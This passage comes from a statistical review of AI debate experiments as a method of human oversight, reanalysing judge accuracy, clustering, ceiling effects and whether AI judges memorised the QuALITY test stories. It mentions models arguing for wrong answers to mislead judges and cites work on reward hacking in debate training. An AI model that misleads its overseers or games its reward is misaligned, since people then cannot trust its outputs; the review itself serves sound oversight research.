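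Khan and colleagues do not report *ρ*, but another of their results gives a rough idea of it. When they combined several judges' verdicts on the same question, giving confident judges more weight, debate accuracy rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Combining verdicts only helps if judges make different mistakes. If question difficulty follows a beta distribution, a common model for such data, a simple majority of five judges would be right about 99% of the time with *ρ* = 0, 96% with 0.1 and 92% with 0.3 (calculated). The reported figures fit a value near 0.1 better than one near 0.3, but the confidence weighting adds some accuracy of its own, and *ρ* may be different in consultancy.

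A low value would make sense, because the software generated a new transcript for every judge. Two judges with the same question read different debates about the same story and answers, so a misleading argument in one transcript could not affect them both.

### Why the adjustment may be too harsh

Debate and consultancy used the same 47 questions, but the calculation above treats them as two separate samples. A question that is equally hard under both protocols lowers both accuracies without changing the difference between them.

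Let *r* be the correlation between a question's difficulty in debate and its difficulty in consultancy. If correctness varies about equally in both protocols, the variance of the gap is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* − *mρr* (calculated). With *r* = 0 this is the ordinary design effect. With *r* = 1 it falls to 1 − *ρ*, which is less than 1, so a paired analysis would be more precise than one that treats all verdicts as independent. With five judgements per question, the published p-values are too small if *r* is below 0.8 and too large if it is above 0.8, whatever the value of *ρ*.

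The correlation is probably lower than 0.8, judging by the team's analysis of all 161 wrong verdicts. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge could not get key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the debater on the correct side had chosen its quotations badly. The correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations in 26% of the wrong debate verdicts but only 5% of the wrong consultancy verdicts. Some questions therefore seem hard for debate in particular.

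Differences between judges cancel in a similar way. Each judge gave about 11 verdicts (calculated) under each of the four protocols, so a generally skilful judge raised accuracy in all of them. Khan and colleagues do not report a mixed-effects model, which would account for both kinds of pairing by estimating how much individual judges and questions shift the odds of a correct verdict.

If *ρ* is near 0.1, the factor is between 0.9 and 1.4. The static result is significant across that range, while the interactive result may or may not be. Combining the two versions gives a 10-point gap on about 476 verdicts per method, which stays significant even with *ρ* = 0.3 and without adjusting for pairing (p = 0.03, calculated). It is fairly safe to say that debate beat consultancy on these questions with these judges.

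The pilots provide evidence from other questions, which is more useful here than evidence from other judges. Six of the seven pilots included both methods, and consultancy did worse than debate in all six. If the methods were equally good, six results in the same direction would occur about 3% of the time (calculated). These pilots used 128 questions that do not appear in the final test.

The pilots are not clean replications, since the same judges took part throughout and the team changed its models and prompts along the way. The team also did not control for total transcript length in the early pilots. From the sixth pilot on, it gave consultants twice as many words per round as each debater, so that debate could not win by supplying more text, and debate still won.

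### Judges chosen for agreement

The team narrowed 30 recruits to 21 by removing everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other workers, and everyone whose written explanations it rated as low quality. It avoided selecting on accuracy because someone supervising an AI on questions without known answers would have no accuracy scores. The team later found that ranking the workers by agreement gave much the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

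The 88% figure therefore describes the better judges in a vetted pool, after weeks of paid practice. It is limited evidence about people in general, although an AI developer would presumably select and train its raters too.

It is less clear how selection affected the gap between debate and consultancy. Removing weak judges may have narrowed the gap, if a lone consultant can easily mislead them, or widened it, if they get lost in an argument between two debaters. Among the 21 judges who remained, accuracy varied less from judge to judge in debate than in consultancy, mainly because judges differed so much in how they coped with consultants arguing for the wrong answer. That is weak evidence that selection narrowed the gap, but with about 11 verdicts per judge in each protocol, much of the variation is chance.

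A larger problem is that when a misleading argument fools most judges, the filter would remove the few who saw through it. Agreement tracked accuracy here because the majority was usually right. Debate is meant for questions that people cannot check for themselves, so the majority may be wrong more often in real use than it was with science-fiction stories.

### The 28-point gain over direct answering

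The 60% figure for direct answering comes from a separate experiment that began three weeks after the final test. Judges gave 480 verdicts on 24 other questions, without seeing any transcript. The 28-point gain is therefore a difference in accuracy between two sets of questions, and Khan and colleagues caution that difficulty may vary between sets.

Clustering matters more for this figure than for the others because each question received 20 verdicts. People guessing between two answers about a story they don't know are likely to share hunches about which one sounds right. If *ρ* = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the 480 verdicts are equivalent to only 72 independent ones. The 95% interval for direct answering then runs from 49% to 71%. If *ρ* is the same for the static debates, the gain could be from about 15 to 41 points (all calculated).

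Even the bottom of that range is a large benefit. The 47 test questions were not especially easy to guess, since GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% on them without a transcript. The trial shows that people did far better with debate than with no help, but the exact 28-point figure deserves little weight. The 10-point gain over consultancy is better measured, because both methods used the same questions.

### COVID-19 claims and prior beliefs

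*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject people have strong feelings about. The researchers screened 650 people on the recruitment site Prolific and selected 68, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. Judges rated a claim as true or false, questioned one or two GPT-4o advisers over three rounds, and then rated it again. The paper also covers climate claims, but only AI judges assessed those.

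After removing low-quality sessions, the researchers had 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after | Debate's lead after the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10.1 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

The abstract describes the 15.2 and 4.7 points as improvements from debate, which could mislead readers. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, but consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate.

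For sceptical judges, the main text gives p = 0.2 for debate's lead, but a figure caption gives p < 0.01. An ordinary two-proportion test gives p = 0.3 (calculated), so the main text is more accurate and the lead is not significant. There is also no good evidence that debate's advantage depends on prior belief, since the researchers' own test of that difference gives p = 0.13.

Participants completed an average of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies. Dividing the 448 debates by 8.8 gives about 51 people, so some of the 68 participants seem to have taken part only in consultancies (calculated). The overall 10-point lead has a p-value of 0.001 if all 896 sessions are treated as independent. The p-value rises to 0.01 if sessions by the same person are correlated at *ρ* = 0.1, and to 0.07 at *ρ* = 0.3 (all calculated). As in the 2024 trial, these figures don't account for people judging under both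 protocols, so they are somewhat pessimistic.

The researchers fit mixed-effects models with a term for each participant, which accounts for repeated judging. The models have no term for the claim, although each claim appeared in about seven sessions on average (calculated). Some claims are surely easier to argue for than others, so the models probably underestimate the uncertainty somewhat.

The consultancy sessions were also slightly imbalanced. For mainstream judges, the consultant argued for the correct answer in 108 sessions and the wrong one in 119. Giving the two groups equal weight, as Khan and colleagues do, would raise mainstream judges' consultancy accuracy only from 56% to 57% (calculated).

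### One debate per person

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, each person judged only once, and a typical condition had about one person for each of the 100 questions. Some clustering remains because the questions come in groups of ten on the same scientific topic. Among the study's AI judges, the correlation within a topic was at most 0.04. If people are similar, the design effect for a group of 92 people is at most about 1.3 (calculated).

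The study's 507 participants were divided among five conditions. The headline result comes from 92 people who answered a question, read a debate about it and answered again. The consultancy condition had 80 people. The advance power calculation was for an interaction between protocol and prior belief, not for the difference between debate and consultancy. With groups of 92 and 80, the study had 80% power only if final accuracy differed by at least about 21 points. For a 10-point difference, its power was about 26% (both figures are calculated).

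Accuracy in the debate condition rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, or from 38 correct answers to 53. Nineteen people switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. McNemar's test, which asks whether switches in the two directions are equally likely, gives p = 0.003 for these counts (calculated). The published p-value of 0.028 is higher because it includes a Holm correction for the study's many other tests. These results are good evidence that people's answers improved.

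The result is weaker evidence that judges ended up better than guessing. Their final answers were correct in 53 of 92 cases, while guessing would average 46. Guessing would produce a result at least that far from 46 about 18% of the time, and the 95% interval for final accuracy runs from 47% to 68% (both calculated). Judges started below 50% largely because about half of them held a false belief about the general topic, and the team had written the wrong answers to fit that belief. These judges improved from 20% to 44%, still below 50%. Judges with correct general beliefs improved from 62% to 70%.

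In two other conditions, participants read a debate and answered again before discussing it with other people or with AI models, so up to that point they had done the same task as the 92. Accuracy rose by 11 percentage points among 127 people in one condition and by 4 among 105 in the other. Across all three conditions, the accuracy of the 324 participants rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, which is clearly above guessing (p = 0.002, calculated).

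Debate therefore seems to have left people better than chance, but the combined gain is 10 points, compared with 16 in the headline group. That group had the lowest starting accuracy and the largest gain of the three. An unusually low starting score tends to rise on a second measurement even without a debate, so chance probably contributed to the 16 points. The study also reports gains of 19 points from majority voting, but the researchers calculated these by sorting the same participants into groups of three, so they are not additional evidence.

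### Did debate beat consultancy?

Consultancy accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, with an adjusted p-value of 1.0. Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy "whereas consultancy does not". A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another do not show that the groups differ, because the second estimate may be imprecise. Showing a difference requires a direct comparison, which the paper does not report for human judges. The published counts allow one, but the result depends on how one accounts for the judges' first answers.

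| Comparison (all calculated) | Debate's advantage | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 9 points | −6 to 24 | 0.24 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for first answers | 12 points | −1 to 26 | 0.08 |
| Change in accuracy | 19 points | 2 to 36 | 0.03 |

The debate group started 10 points lower than the consultancy group. Comparing final accuracy ignores this gap, and comparing changes counts all of it in debate's favour. The middle row estimates what each group would have scored with the same mix of right and wrong first answers, and is probably the fairest of the three comparisons. None of these p-values is corrected for multiple tests. The data lean towards debate but don't establish that it beats consultancy.

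False general beliefs were also more common in the debate group (49%) than in the consultancy group (40%) (calculated). Carro and colleagues say they assigned people to questions at random but do not say whether they also assigned them to protocols at random. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They removed those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and removed some others at random to balance the belief groups. The attention check came after the debate or consultancy, so the protocol could have influenced who remained.

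The counts also suggest that debate's advantage over consultancy comes from people keeping right first answers more often, rather than from correcting wrong ones. Among people whose first answer was right, 34 of 38 (89%) kept it after a debate, compared with 23 of 41 (56%) after a consultancy. Among those whose first answer was wrong, 19 of 54 (35%) corrected it after a debate, compared with 16 of 39 (41%) after a consultancy (all calculated).

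Mainstream judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* followed the same pattern. They switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies, and from wrong to right in 15.5% (calculated) of sessions under both protocols. Sceptical judges showed no significant difference in switching.

This pattern came from looking through the data afterwards, so it needs a planned test. A simple explanation is that nobody contradicts a consultant who argues for the wrong answer, so some people who were right will change their minds. If that explains most of debate's lead over consultancy, the lead partly reflects how harmful consultancy is as a baseline, and it might shrink if debate were compared with an adviser who is usually right.

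### Transfer to related questions

In another condition, 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% for people who answered the question they had seen debated. The difference is −0.8 points, with an interval from −15.0 to 13.3. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions.

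The interval does not support that conclusion, because it includes accuracy on the new question from 13 points lower than on the debated one, which is below guessing, to 15 points higher. Failing to find a difference in a small sample is not evidence that the two accuracies are equal. To show with 80% power that they are within 5 points of each other, the study would have needed about 1,700 people in each condition (calculated).

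The experiment also lacks a suitable baseline for measuring a gain. The 89 participants scored 50.6% before the debate, but they answered a different question afterwards. Their final score is also not significantly above guessing (p = 0.14 before any correction, calculated). A control group that answered the second question without reading a debate would show how many people get it right anyway.

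Some transfer between questions would be unsurprising, because the ten questions on each topic all depend on one general fact, such as whether supersonic passenger aircraft have ever flown. Someone who learns from a debate that Concorde carried passengers can work out the answers to several other questions about supersonic flight. To find out whether debate improves people's judgement more broadly, researchers would need follow-up questions that the same fact does not answer.

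## Judge accuracy close to its maximum

In the 2024 trial, human judges were right in 88% of debates. Readers who had the whole story had earlier scored 89% on similar questions. If nobody can score much above 89%, debate helped the judges almost as much as reading the story would have, and a better protocol could hardly have raised their accuracy. If the limit is close to 100%, their accuracy could still have risen substantially. The two scores are consistent with either limit, but other results from the same trial favour the higher one.

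### Where the limits come from

A judge who guesses on a two-option question is right half of the time, so the protocol can account for only the 50 percentage points above that. Several factors keep the highest achievable accuracy below 100%.

Some answer keys are wrong, which lowers the maximum accuracy a judge can score. If a share *e* of the questions have wrong keys, a judge who finds the true answer with probability *a* scores *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*. The second term counts the judge's mistakes that match a wrong key. With 5% wrong keys, the formula gives a perfect judge 95% and a guesser 50%, and a true difference of 10 points between two protocols shrinks to 9. Arguable questions also lower the maximum, because even an excellent judge has to guess which answer the question writer preferred.

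Khan and colleagues also found mistakes by the judges. In 4% of the wrong debate verdicts, the judge's written explanation supported the other answer, so the judge had apparently picked the wrong one by accident. In 25% of them, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. Since 12% of debate verdicts were wrong, these mistakes affected about 0.5% and 3% of all debates (calculated).

Michael and colleagues estimated the maximum judge accuracy for their 2023 study by asking the debaters, who had read the story, to rate the official answer after each debate. The debaters rated it completely arguable 10% of the time and probably or certainly wrong 3% of the time. If judges get half of the arguable questions right, the maximum is about 92.5%, 8.5 points above the 84% that judges achieved in human debates.

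The real maximum may be higher, as the team acknowledges, because people can sometimes guess the intended answer even when they disagree with it. The team blamed a bad question for only 13% of the wrong debate verdicts, or about 3 of the 154 debates (calculated). The two best judges were right in all 36 of their debates. If the maximum were 92.5%, flawless judges would achieve this only 6% of the time (calculated), although selecting the two best judges afterwards makes a lucky streak more likely. One of the study's authors expected noisy questions to limit measurement somewhere above 90%.

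### Why 89% is too low

Khan and colleagues took the 89% accuracy for people who had read the stories from Pang and colleagues and did not test such readers themselves. The figure is the accuracy of a majority vote of three readers on each hard question. The votes were correct on 93.5% of all 367 questions in the sample and 97.0% of the easy ones, which implies that about 160 questions were hard. The 95% interval for the 89% therefore runs from about 84% to 94% (calculated).

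The trial's questions were easier for someone with the text, because every untimed reader had answered them correctly and only one wrong option remained. Khan and colleagues therefore describe 89% as a lower bound on expert performance. However, the 89% comes from a vote among three readers, and a single reader would probably do somewhat worse.

Verdicts pooled from several judges are better evidence about the maximum. Khan and colleagues found that pooled verdicts in debate were right 95% to 98% of the time. On 47 questions, 98% means 46 correct answers, so bad answer keys cannot have capped accuracy at 89%, or even 92.5%, on this set. But for new questions chosen in the same way, the 95% interval around 46 out of 47 runs from 89% to nearly 100% (calculated).

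The pooled figure doesn't show what one judge can achieve with one debate. Each judge read a newly generated transcript, so six judges could draw on six different selections of quotations. Khan and colleagues leave open whether pooling mainly cancelled out the judges' mistakes or the debaters'. Pooling raised accuracy in consultancy too, but there it changes the protocol, because the consultant's side was random each time. A group of judges had usually heard arguments for both answers, much as in a debate.

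Pooling judges' votes works best when the judges are accurate and make different mistakes. A majority vote of three independent judges would be right 96% of the time if each judge were right 88% of the time, but only 66% if each were right 61% of the time (calculated). In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people were right about 61% of the time after a debate, and majority votes in groups of three were right 62.5% of the time. Repeating the vote with one AI model also has limited use. Three votes by GPT-4-Turbo removed 19% of its errors in debate, but further votes did not improve accuracy.

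### What a ceiling could hide

Human accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92% in all of Khan and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4-class debaters, which ranged from GPT-4 with no selection of arguments to GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16. The team presents this as evidence that debate works across many models and set-ups. But accuracy this close to its maximum would look just as stable if the debaters were getting much better.

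The range is also about what chance would produce. If each experiment split its verdicts evenly between protocols, it had between about 80 and 340 verdicts on static debates. Seven samples of those sizes would typically spread over about 7 points even if the true accuracy were the same in all of them (calculated). The experiments also used different questions. For both reasons, they can't show whether stronger GPT-4-class debaters helped. Debater strength does matter over a wider range, because accuracy with the clearly weaker debaters, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1, was lower than in any of the GPT-4 results.

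A ceiling could also explain why judges who questioned the debaters did no better than judges who read a finished transcript. Khan and colleagues call this result surprising, but with accuracy limited to 89%, no other result was likely. The pooled verdicts, however, suggest judges had room to improve. Even so, with about 240 verdicts per version, the trial had 80% power to detect only differences of about 8 points or more (calculated).

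Detecting a halved error rate also takes more data when accuracy is already high. For 80% power, detecting a drop from 40% to 20% takes about 80 independent verdicts per protocol, while detecting a drop from 10% to 5% takes about 430 (calculated).

### How much of the gap debate closes

Performance gap recovered (PGR) measures accuracy relative to both a lower and an upper reference point:

PGR = (protocol accuracy − naive accuracy) / (expert accuracy − naive accuracy)

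Naive accuracy is the judge's accuracy in direct answering, and expert accuracy is its accuracy with the full text. A PGR of 0% means the protocol is no better than direct answering, and 100% means it is as good as reading the text.

Khan and colleagues measured all three accuracies for GPT-4-Turbo as a judge: 48% naive, 75.6% with debate and 92.5% with the text. Debate's PGR is therefore 27.6/44.5, or 62%. (This 92.5% matches the estimated maximum in the 2023 study only by coincidence.)

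The expert figure for human judges is missing, and the result depends heavily on the figure used in its place. All PGR values below use a naive accuracy of 60%.

| Assumed expert accuracy | Basis | PGR of consultancy (78%) | PGR of debate (88%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | Readers in Pang and colleagues | 62% | 97% |
| 92.5% | Estimate by Michael and colleagues | 55% | 86% |
| 98% | Best pooled debate accuracy | 47% | 74% |
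| 100% | No errors | 45% | 70% |

Debate appears to have closed 97% of the gap if the reference is 89%, but about 70% if it is 100%. The lower reference also implies that pooled debate, at 98% accuracy, recovered 131% of the gap (calculated), which looks impossible. The correct reference is the accuracy of one person who has read the story, which nobody measured on these 47 questions. Such a reader would sometimes make mistakes, so 100% is probably too high. A PGR of roughly 70% to 85% is more defensible than 97%, but that range is also uncertain because the naive figure comes from different questions.

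### Points, errors and odds

Gains look small in percentage points when accuracy is already close to its maximum. The next table shows the same results as the share of errors removed and as the change in the odds of a correct verdict (the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong). The last three columns are calculated.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Gain in points | Errors removed | Odds multiplied by |
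|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people: direct answering v debate | 60% v 88% | 28 | 70% | 4.9 |
| Khan and colleagues, people: consultancy v debate | 78% v 88% | 10 | 45% | 2.1 |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo: direct answering v debate | 48% v 75.6% | 27.6 | 53% | 3.4 |
| Michael and colleagues, people: consultancy v debate | 74% v 84% | 10 | 38% | 1.8 |
| Carro and colleagues, people: before v after debate | 41.3% v 57.6% | 16.3 | 28% | 1.9 |
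| Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2: before v after debate | 84.8% v 90.4% | 5.6 | 37% | 1.7 |
| Carro and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash: before v after debate | 92.9% v 96.0% | 3.0 | 43% | 1.8 |

People in the 2026 experiment gained about five times as many percentage points as Gemini 3 Flash, but the two gains are almost the same when measured in odds, and Gemini 3 Flash removed a larger share of its errors. A developer who wants to use verdicts as training labels may care more about the share of wrong labels than about the points gained.

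Expressing a gain in accuracy as a reduction in errors does not make the result more certain. Gemini 3 Flash went from 14 errors to 8 in 198 verdicts (calculated), which is not a significant change. The size of the reduction also depends on the highest accuracy a judge could reach. If 7.5% of verdicts were bound to be wrong because of flawed questions, the 10-point gain over consultancy in the 2024 trial would have removed 69% of the avoidable errors instead of 45% of all errors (calculated).

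The commercial AI judges tested by Carro and colleagues started with accuracies between 84% and 93% when given no assigned beliefs, which the researchers say left little room for improvement. The highest achievable accuracy may be below 100%, because the researchers wrote the true and false statements themselves and no domain experts checked them. Limited room for improvement can explain small gains, but not declines such as Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%.

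A protocol also has little room to improve people's judgments when the model advising them is already accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of simple ways to help people judge answers with a model's assistance. Neither found an overall improvement over consulting the model freely. The researchers note that the model was already highly accurate, and that their simple protocols and two-option questions limit what can be concluded from the null results.

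### Plateaus with other causes

Accuracy can level off well below the maximum the questions allow. Elasky and colleagues rejudged one set of coding transcripts with a stronger model, replacing a 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with a 122-billion-parameter one. Macro-F1 rose only from 0.83 to 0.84 under debate but from 0.69 to 0.81 under consultancy, so debate's lead shrank from 14 points to 3.

The critic, rather than the test, probably limited the judges' scores, although the pattern resembles a ceiling effect. A judge who mostly follows the critic will repeat the critic's mistakes, and in the pairings where debate helped, judges who saw the critic's view scored within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1.

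In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, accuracy under debate training also leveled off, but it stayed below the level reached by training on the true answers, so higher accuracy was possible on the test. The researchers have no full explanation, but they found that debaters learned to point out mistakes much more easily than to persuade a judge to adopt the right solution.

Kenton and colleagues also found that judges could be more accurate than they were with debate. On tasks with a hidden article, all four AI judges did better when given the article than when given a debate about it. On text tasks where judges could see everything, changing the debater model made little difference to accuracy. The researchers suggest that judges on these tasks depend less on what the debaters tell them, which would keep accuracy similar across debaters even if it was not close to its maximum.

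### Remedies and their costs

Harder questions would help, but good ones are scarce. Elasky and colleagues surveyed the available benchmarks and found that most were too easy for current models or had unreliable labels. Their logic benchmark had only 120 puzzles, so a 14-point gain on it has a 95% interval from 6 to 23 points. For a gain of the same size on 976 coding problems, the interval is about 11 to 18 points.

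Hard questions can also have worse answer keys. The same team audited BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks graded by automated tests. Their review, done largely by AI models, flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. One task requires a series covering a date range, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January that means ten entries, but the test accepts only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten entries, and the judge approved them, but they failed the test.

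Faulty keys may hurt debate more than other protocols. In the team's earlier experiments on the uncorrected tasks, judges who saw a debate approved 90% of the answers that failed the tests, compared with 30% for judges who saw only the answer. The team traced this mainly to faulty instructions and tests. A critic can also truthfully warn that a sound program will fail a faulty test. The formula above, in which wrong keys shrink every difference by the same proportion, doesn't cover such cases. To fix the benchmark, the team revised 768 tasks and excluded four.

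Macro-F1 keeps judges from scoring well by approving every answer, but it does not raise the maximum score. It is also hard to compare with accuracy on two-option questions, and half of the score can depend on a small class. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the 120 logic puzzles, so half of its judge's score depended on about 45 wrong answers (calculated).

Scores based on confidence can detect improvements that accuracy misses. A judge who moves from 70% to 95% confidence in the correct answer is no more accurate, but the logarithmic part of the 2023 study's score rises from −0.51 to −0.07. The logarithmic score is also sensitive to a few bad verdicts. A judge who gives the official answer a 1% probability scores −6.6, even if that answer is wrong and the judge is right (all scores calculated). The Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, limits this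 penalty. Khan and colleagues used it and found human judges better calibrated in debate than in consultancy.

AI judges' confidence is less useful. Khan and colleagues found GPT-4-Turbo consistently overconfident. It sometimes reversed its verdict when they swapped the order of the answers, but was more than 98% confident both times.

Researchers can also discard uncertain verdicts. In the 2024 trial, dropping static debate verdicts with less than 75% confidence raised accuracy to 94% but left only 65% of the questions. Carro and colleagues raised human accuracy from 61% to 75% by keeping only the 28% of verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. The discarded questions probably include many of those where a supervisor most needs help.

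### Questions too hard to argue

Very hard questions create a floor effect. If the debaters don't know the answer, their arguments help the judge little, and accuracy stays near guessing under every protocol. Khan and colleagues encountered this with GPQA, a set of expert-written questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which GPT-4 scored below 40%. They report, from informal observation, that the debaters lacked the knowledge to build a persuasive case. A null result on such questions would be weak evidence about debate with better-informed debaters. Which questions are too hard also changes as models improve. By 2026, Elasky and colleagues listed graduate-level science among the things that leading models do well.

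Easy questions can also make a poor test because the debater assigned the wrong answer may not defend it. Khan and colleagues found that such debaters often conceded or admitted their errors on general-knowledge and mathematics questions. If they always did, judge accuracy would be 100%, but the debates would not test whether a judge can spot a competent lie.

A useful test needs debaters who can argue both sides well and a judge who cannot answer alone. In early 2024, one research team found that GPQA was too hard for its debaters, and that GPT-4 scored above 70% without a debate on every other dataset the team had tried besides QuALITY. Hiding the QuALITY stories from judges put their accuracy near 50% and left the debaters plenty to quote, so the team recommended this setup to other researchers.

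## AI judges that may have read the test stories in training

Hiding a story from the judge creates an information gap only if the judge does not already know the story. This is a safe assumption for human judges, because the judge's starting probability was between 45% and 55% in 91% of the debates in the 2023 study. It is less safe for AI judges, because the stories are publicly available on Project Gutenberg and developers train models on huge collections of public text.

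Michael and colleagues wrote in a footnote that GPT-4's training data probably included the stories. This did no harm in their own experiment, where GPT-4 only debated and had the full text anyway. But they warned that with an AI judge, it might be hard to guarantee that the verdict came from the debate and not from prior knowledge of the story. Khan and colleagues later used AI judges on questions from the same set, as did Kenton and colleagues.

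### Three kinds of memory

A judge's memory could affect the results in three ways:

- **Answer recall.** The question and the two answers are enough for the judge to remember what happens in the story.
- **Prompted recall.** The judge cannot place the story from the question, but recognises it once a debater quotes a passage or names the characters.
- **Label recall.** The judge saw the QuALITY questions in training with the correct answers marked, and may remember nothing of the story itself.

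An AI judge could realistically recall the answer labels from training, because Khan and colleagues took the 400 questions in their larger test from QuALITY's training set, which exists so that developers can train models on it. Kenton and colleagues drew on the same 400 questions.

The table shows how each kind would bias the results if the judge trusts its memory whenever it has one.

| | Direct answering | Debate and consultancy | Debate's gain over direct answering | Debate's gain over consultancy |
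|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer recall | Higher | Higher | Understated | Understated |
| Prompted recall | Unchanged | Higher | Overstated | Could go either way |
| Label recall | Higher, probably the most | Higher | Understated | Understated |

*Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need* (2025) suggests that label recall mainly affects direct answering. Fine-tuning a model on test questions raised its direct-answering accuracy from 50% to 82% but did not improve its performance in debates. The experiment tested the model as a debater, so it is only indirect evidence about judges.

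Prompted recall could bias the comparison between debate and consultancy in either direction. Remembering the plot helps a judge most when a consultant argues for the wrong answer, which would raise accuracy more in consultancy than in debate. But a debate contains quotations chosen by two opposing sides, so it may be more likely to include a passage the judge recognises.

### What a score of 48% rules out

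Khan and colleagues included direct answering partly to check for contamination. GPT-4-Turbo scored 48% on the 47 test questions, about the same as guessing. Answer recall and label recall would each raise the score above 50%, so this result is evidence against both.

This result does not completely rule out recall from training. The 95% interval for the judge's accuracy runs from about 34% to 62%, and a judge that remembered about a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest would score at the top of that range (calculated). The wrong options were also chosen to be tempting, which could pull a guesser below 50% and hide a little recall. On the 400-question set, Khan and colleagues describe a clear upward trend in the baselines as judge models get stronger. In direct answering, better guessing or more recall could cause such a trend.

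The direct-answering check cannot detect recall prompted by quotations, because the judge sees no quotations in it. If a judge guesses whenever it remembers nothing, its accuracy is 50% plus half the share of answers it remembers. GPT-4-Turbo could therefore have reached its 75.6% in debate by recall and guessing alone, if the transcripts reminded it of the answers to 51% of the questions (calculated). It would still score about 50% in direct answering.

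Other results from the trial make prompted recall on that scale unlikely. Consultants quoted the same stories, and both protocols limited transcripts to 900 words, yet the judge scored only 54% in consultancy. By the same formula, consultancies prompted the judge to recall at most about 8% of the answers. To explain debate's whole lead, debates would have to prompt recall of the answers to about 43 more questions in every 100 than consultancies did (both figures are calculated). The 8% may be too low, since a persuasive consultant could override a faint memory that would still decide an evenly balanced debate, but a difference of 43 is hard to believe.

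The human results support the same conclusion. Human judges who had almost certainly never read the stories were right in 88% of debates on the same 47 questions, so the debates must have contained enough information for a judge with no memory of the story to do better than GPT-4-Turbo did.

### Direct answering by other models

Later research on how models learn new documents provides direct-answering scores for much larger samples of QuALITY questions. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) tested three models on 4,609 questions, giving them the title and author of each text. *Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model on 2,086 questions.

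| Study | Model | Options | Guessing | Without the text | With the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 2 | 50% | 48% | 92.5% |
| *Synthetic continued pretraining* | GPT-3.5 | 4 | 25% | 44.8% | 72.6% |
| *Synthetic continued pretraining* | GPT-4 | 4 | 25% | 51.3% | 86.1% |
| *Synthetic continued pretraining* | Llama 3 8B | 4 | 25% | 39.5% | – |
| Rakotonirina and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 4 | 25% | 43.6% | 82.5% |

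All four models in the larger samples scored well above chance. If GPT-4 knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, it knew 35% of them and would score about 68% with two options (calculated). This is consistent with the 48%, because these samples include easy questions and magazine articles about real events, and the three wrong options may be easy to tell from the right one.

Some of the margin over guessing surely comes from picking the most plausible option. Qwen3-8B also scored 37.5%, compared with 20% for guessing, on five-option questions about fictional patients whose records it hadn't seen. That test has been public since 2024, so memory may have helped there too.

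The scores do not rise steeply over time. Qwen3-8B scored 4 points higher than Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size, but on different questions and with a different prompt. The table includes no frontier models from 2026, which could score much higher, so anyone using one as a judge needs to measure direct answering again.

Researchers outside the debate literature still treat QuALITY as new to the models they test. Rakotonirina and colleagues call their documents uncontaminated and cite as confirmation the models' low scores when tested without the text. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, classify the stories as knowledge that Qwen3 and Olmo models did not see in pre-training. A low score without the text is reasonable evidence that a model cannot answer from the question alone, but weak evidence that the story was absent from its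 training data.

### How much of a book a model can reproduce

In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues obtained nearly the full text of two public-domain novels, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) found that models anyone can download had also memorised large parts of some books, including works by Lewis Carroll and James Joyce.

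These books are among the most reprinted and quoted in English, while the QuALITY stories are mostly forgotten magazine fiction. Memorisation was uneven even among famous books. Ahmed and colleagues mainly chose titles that another model was known to have memorised, but most of their experiments on copyrighted books recovered 10% of the text or less. They do not claim to have extracted as much text as possible.

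A model trained on a story may also be unable to answer questions about it. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Llama 3 8B did worse on the QuALITY questions after further training on the texts themselves. Its accuracy rose to 56.2% only after training on 455 million tokens of synthetic text about the same material, roughly 350 times the length of the originals (calculated). This result suggests that an 8-billion-parameter judge would gain little usable knowledge of the plot from a few copies of an obscure story, though a larger model may learn more from a single copy.

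Memorised text can also mislead a model. *Speak, Memory* (2023) hid character names in passages from books and asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to fill them in. The models' wrong answers came more often from books they had memorised than from books they had not. A judge that confuses an obscure story with a famous one could become less accurate after reading the quotations.

### Tests for prompted recall

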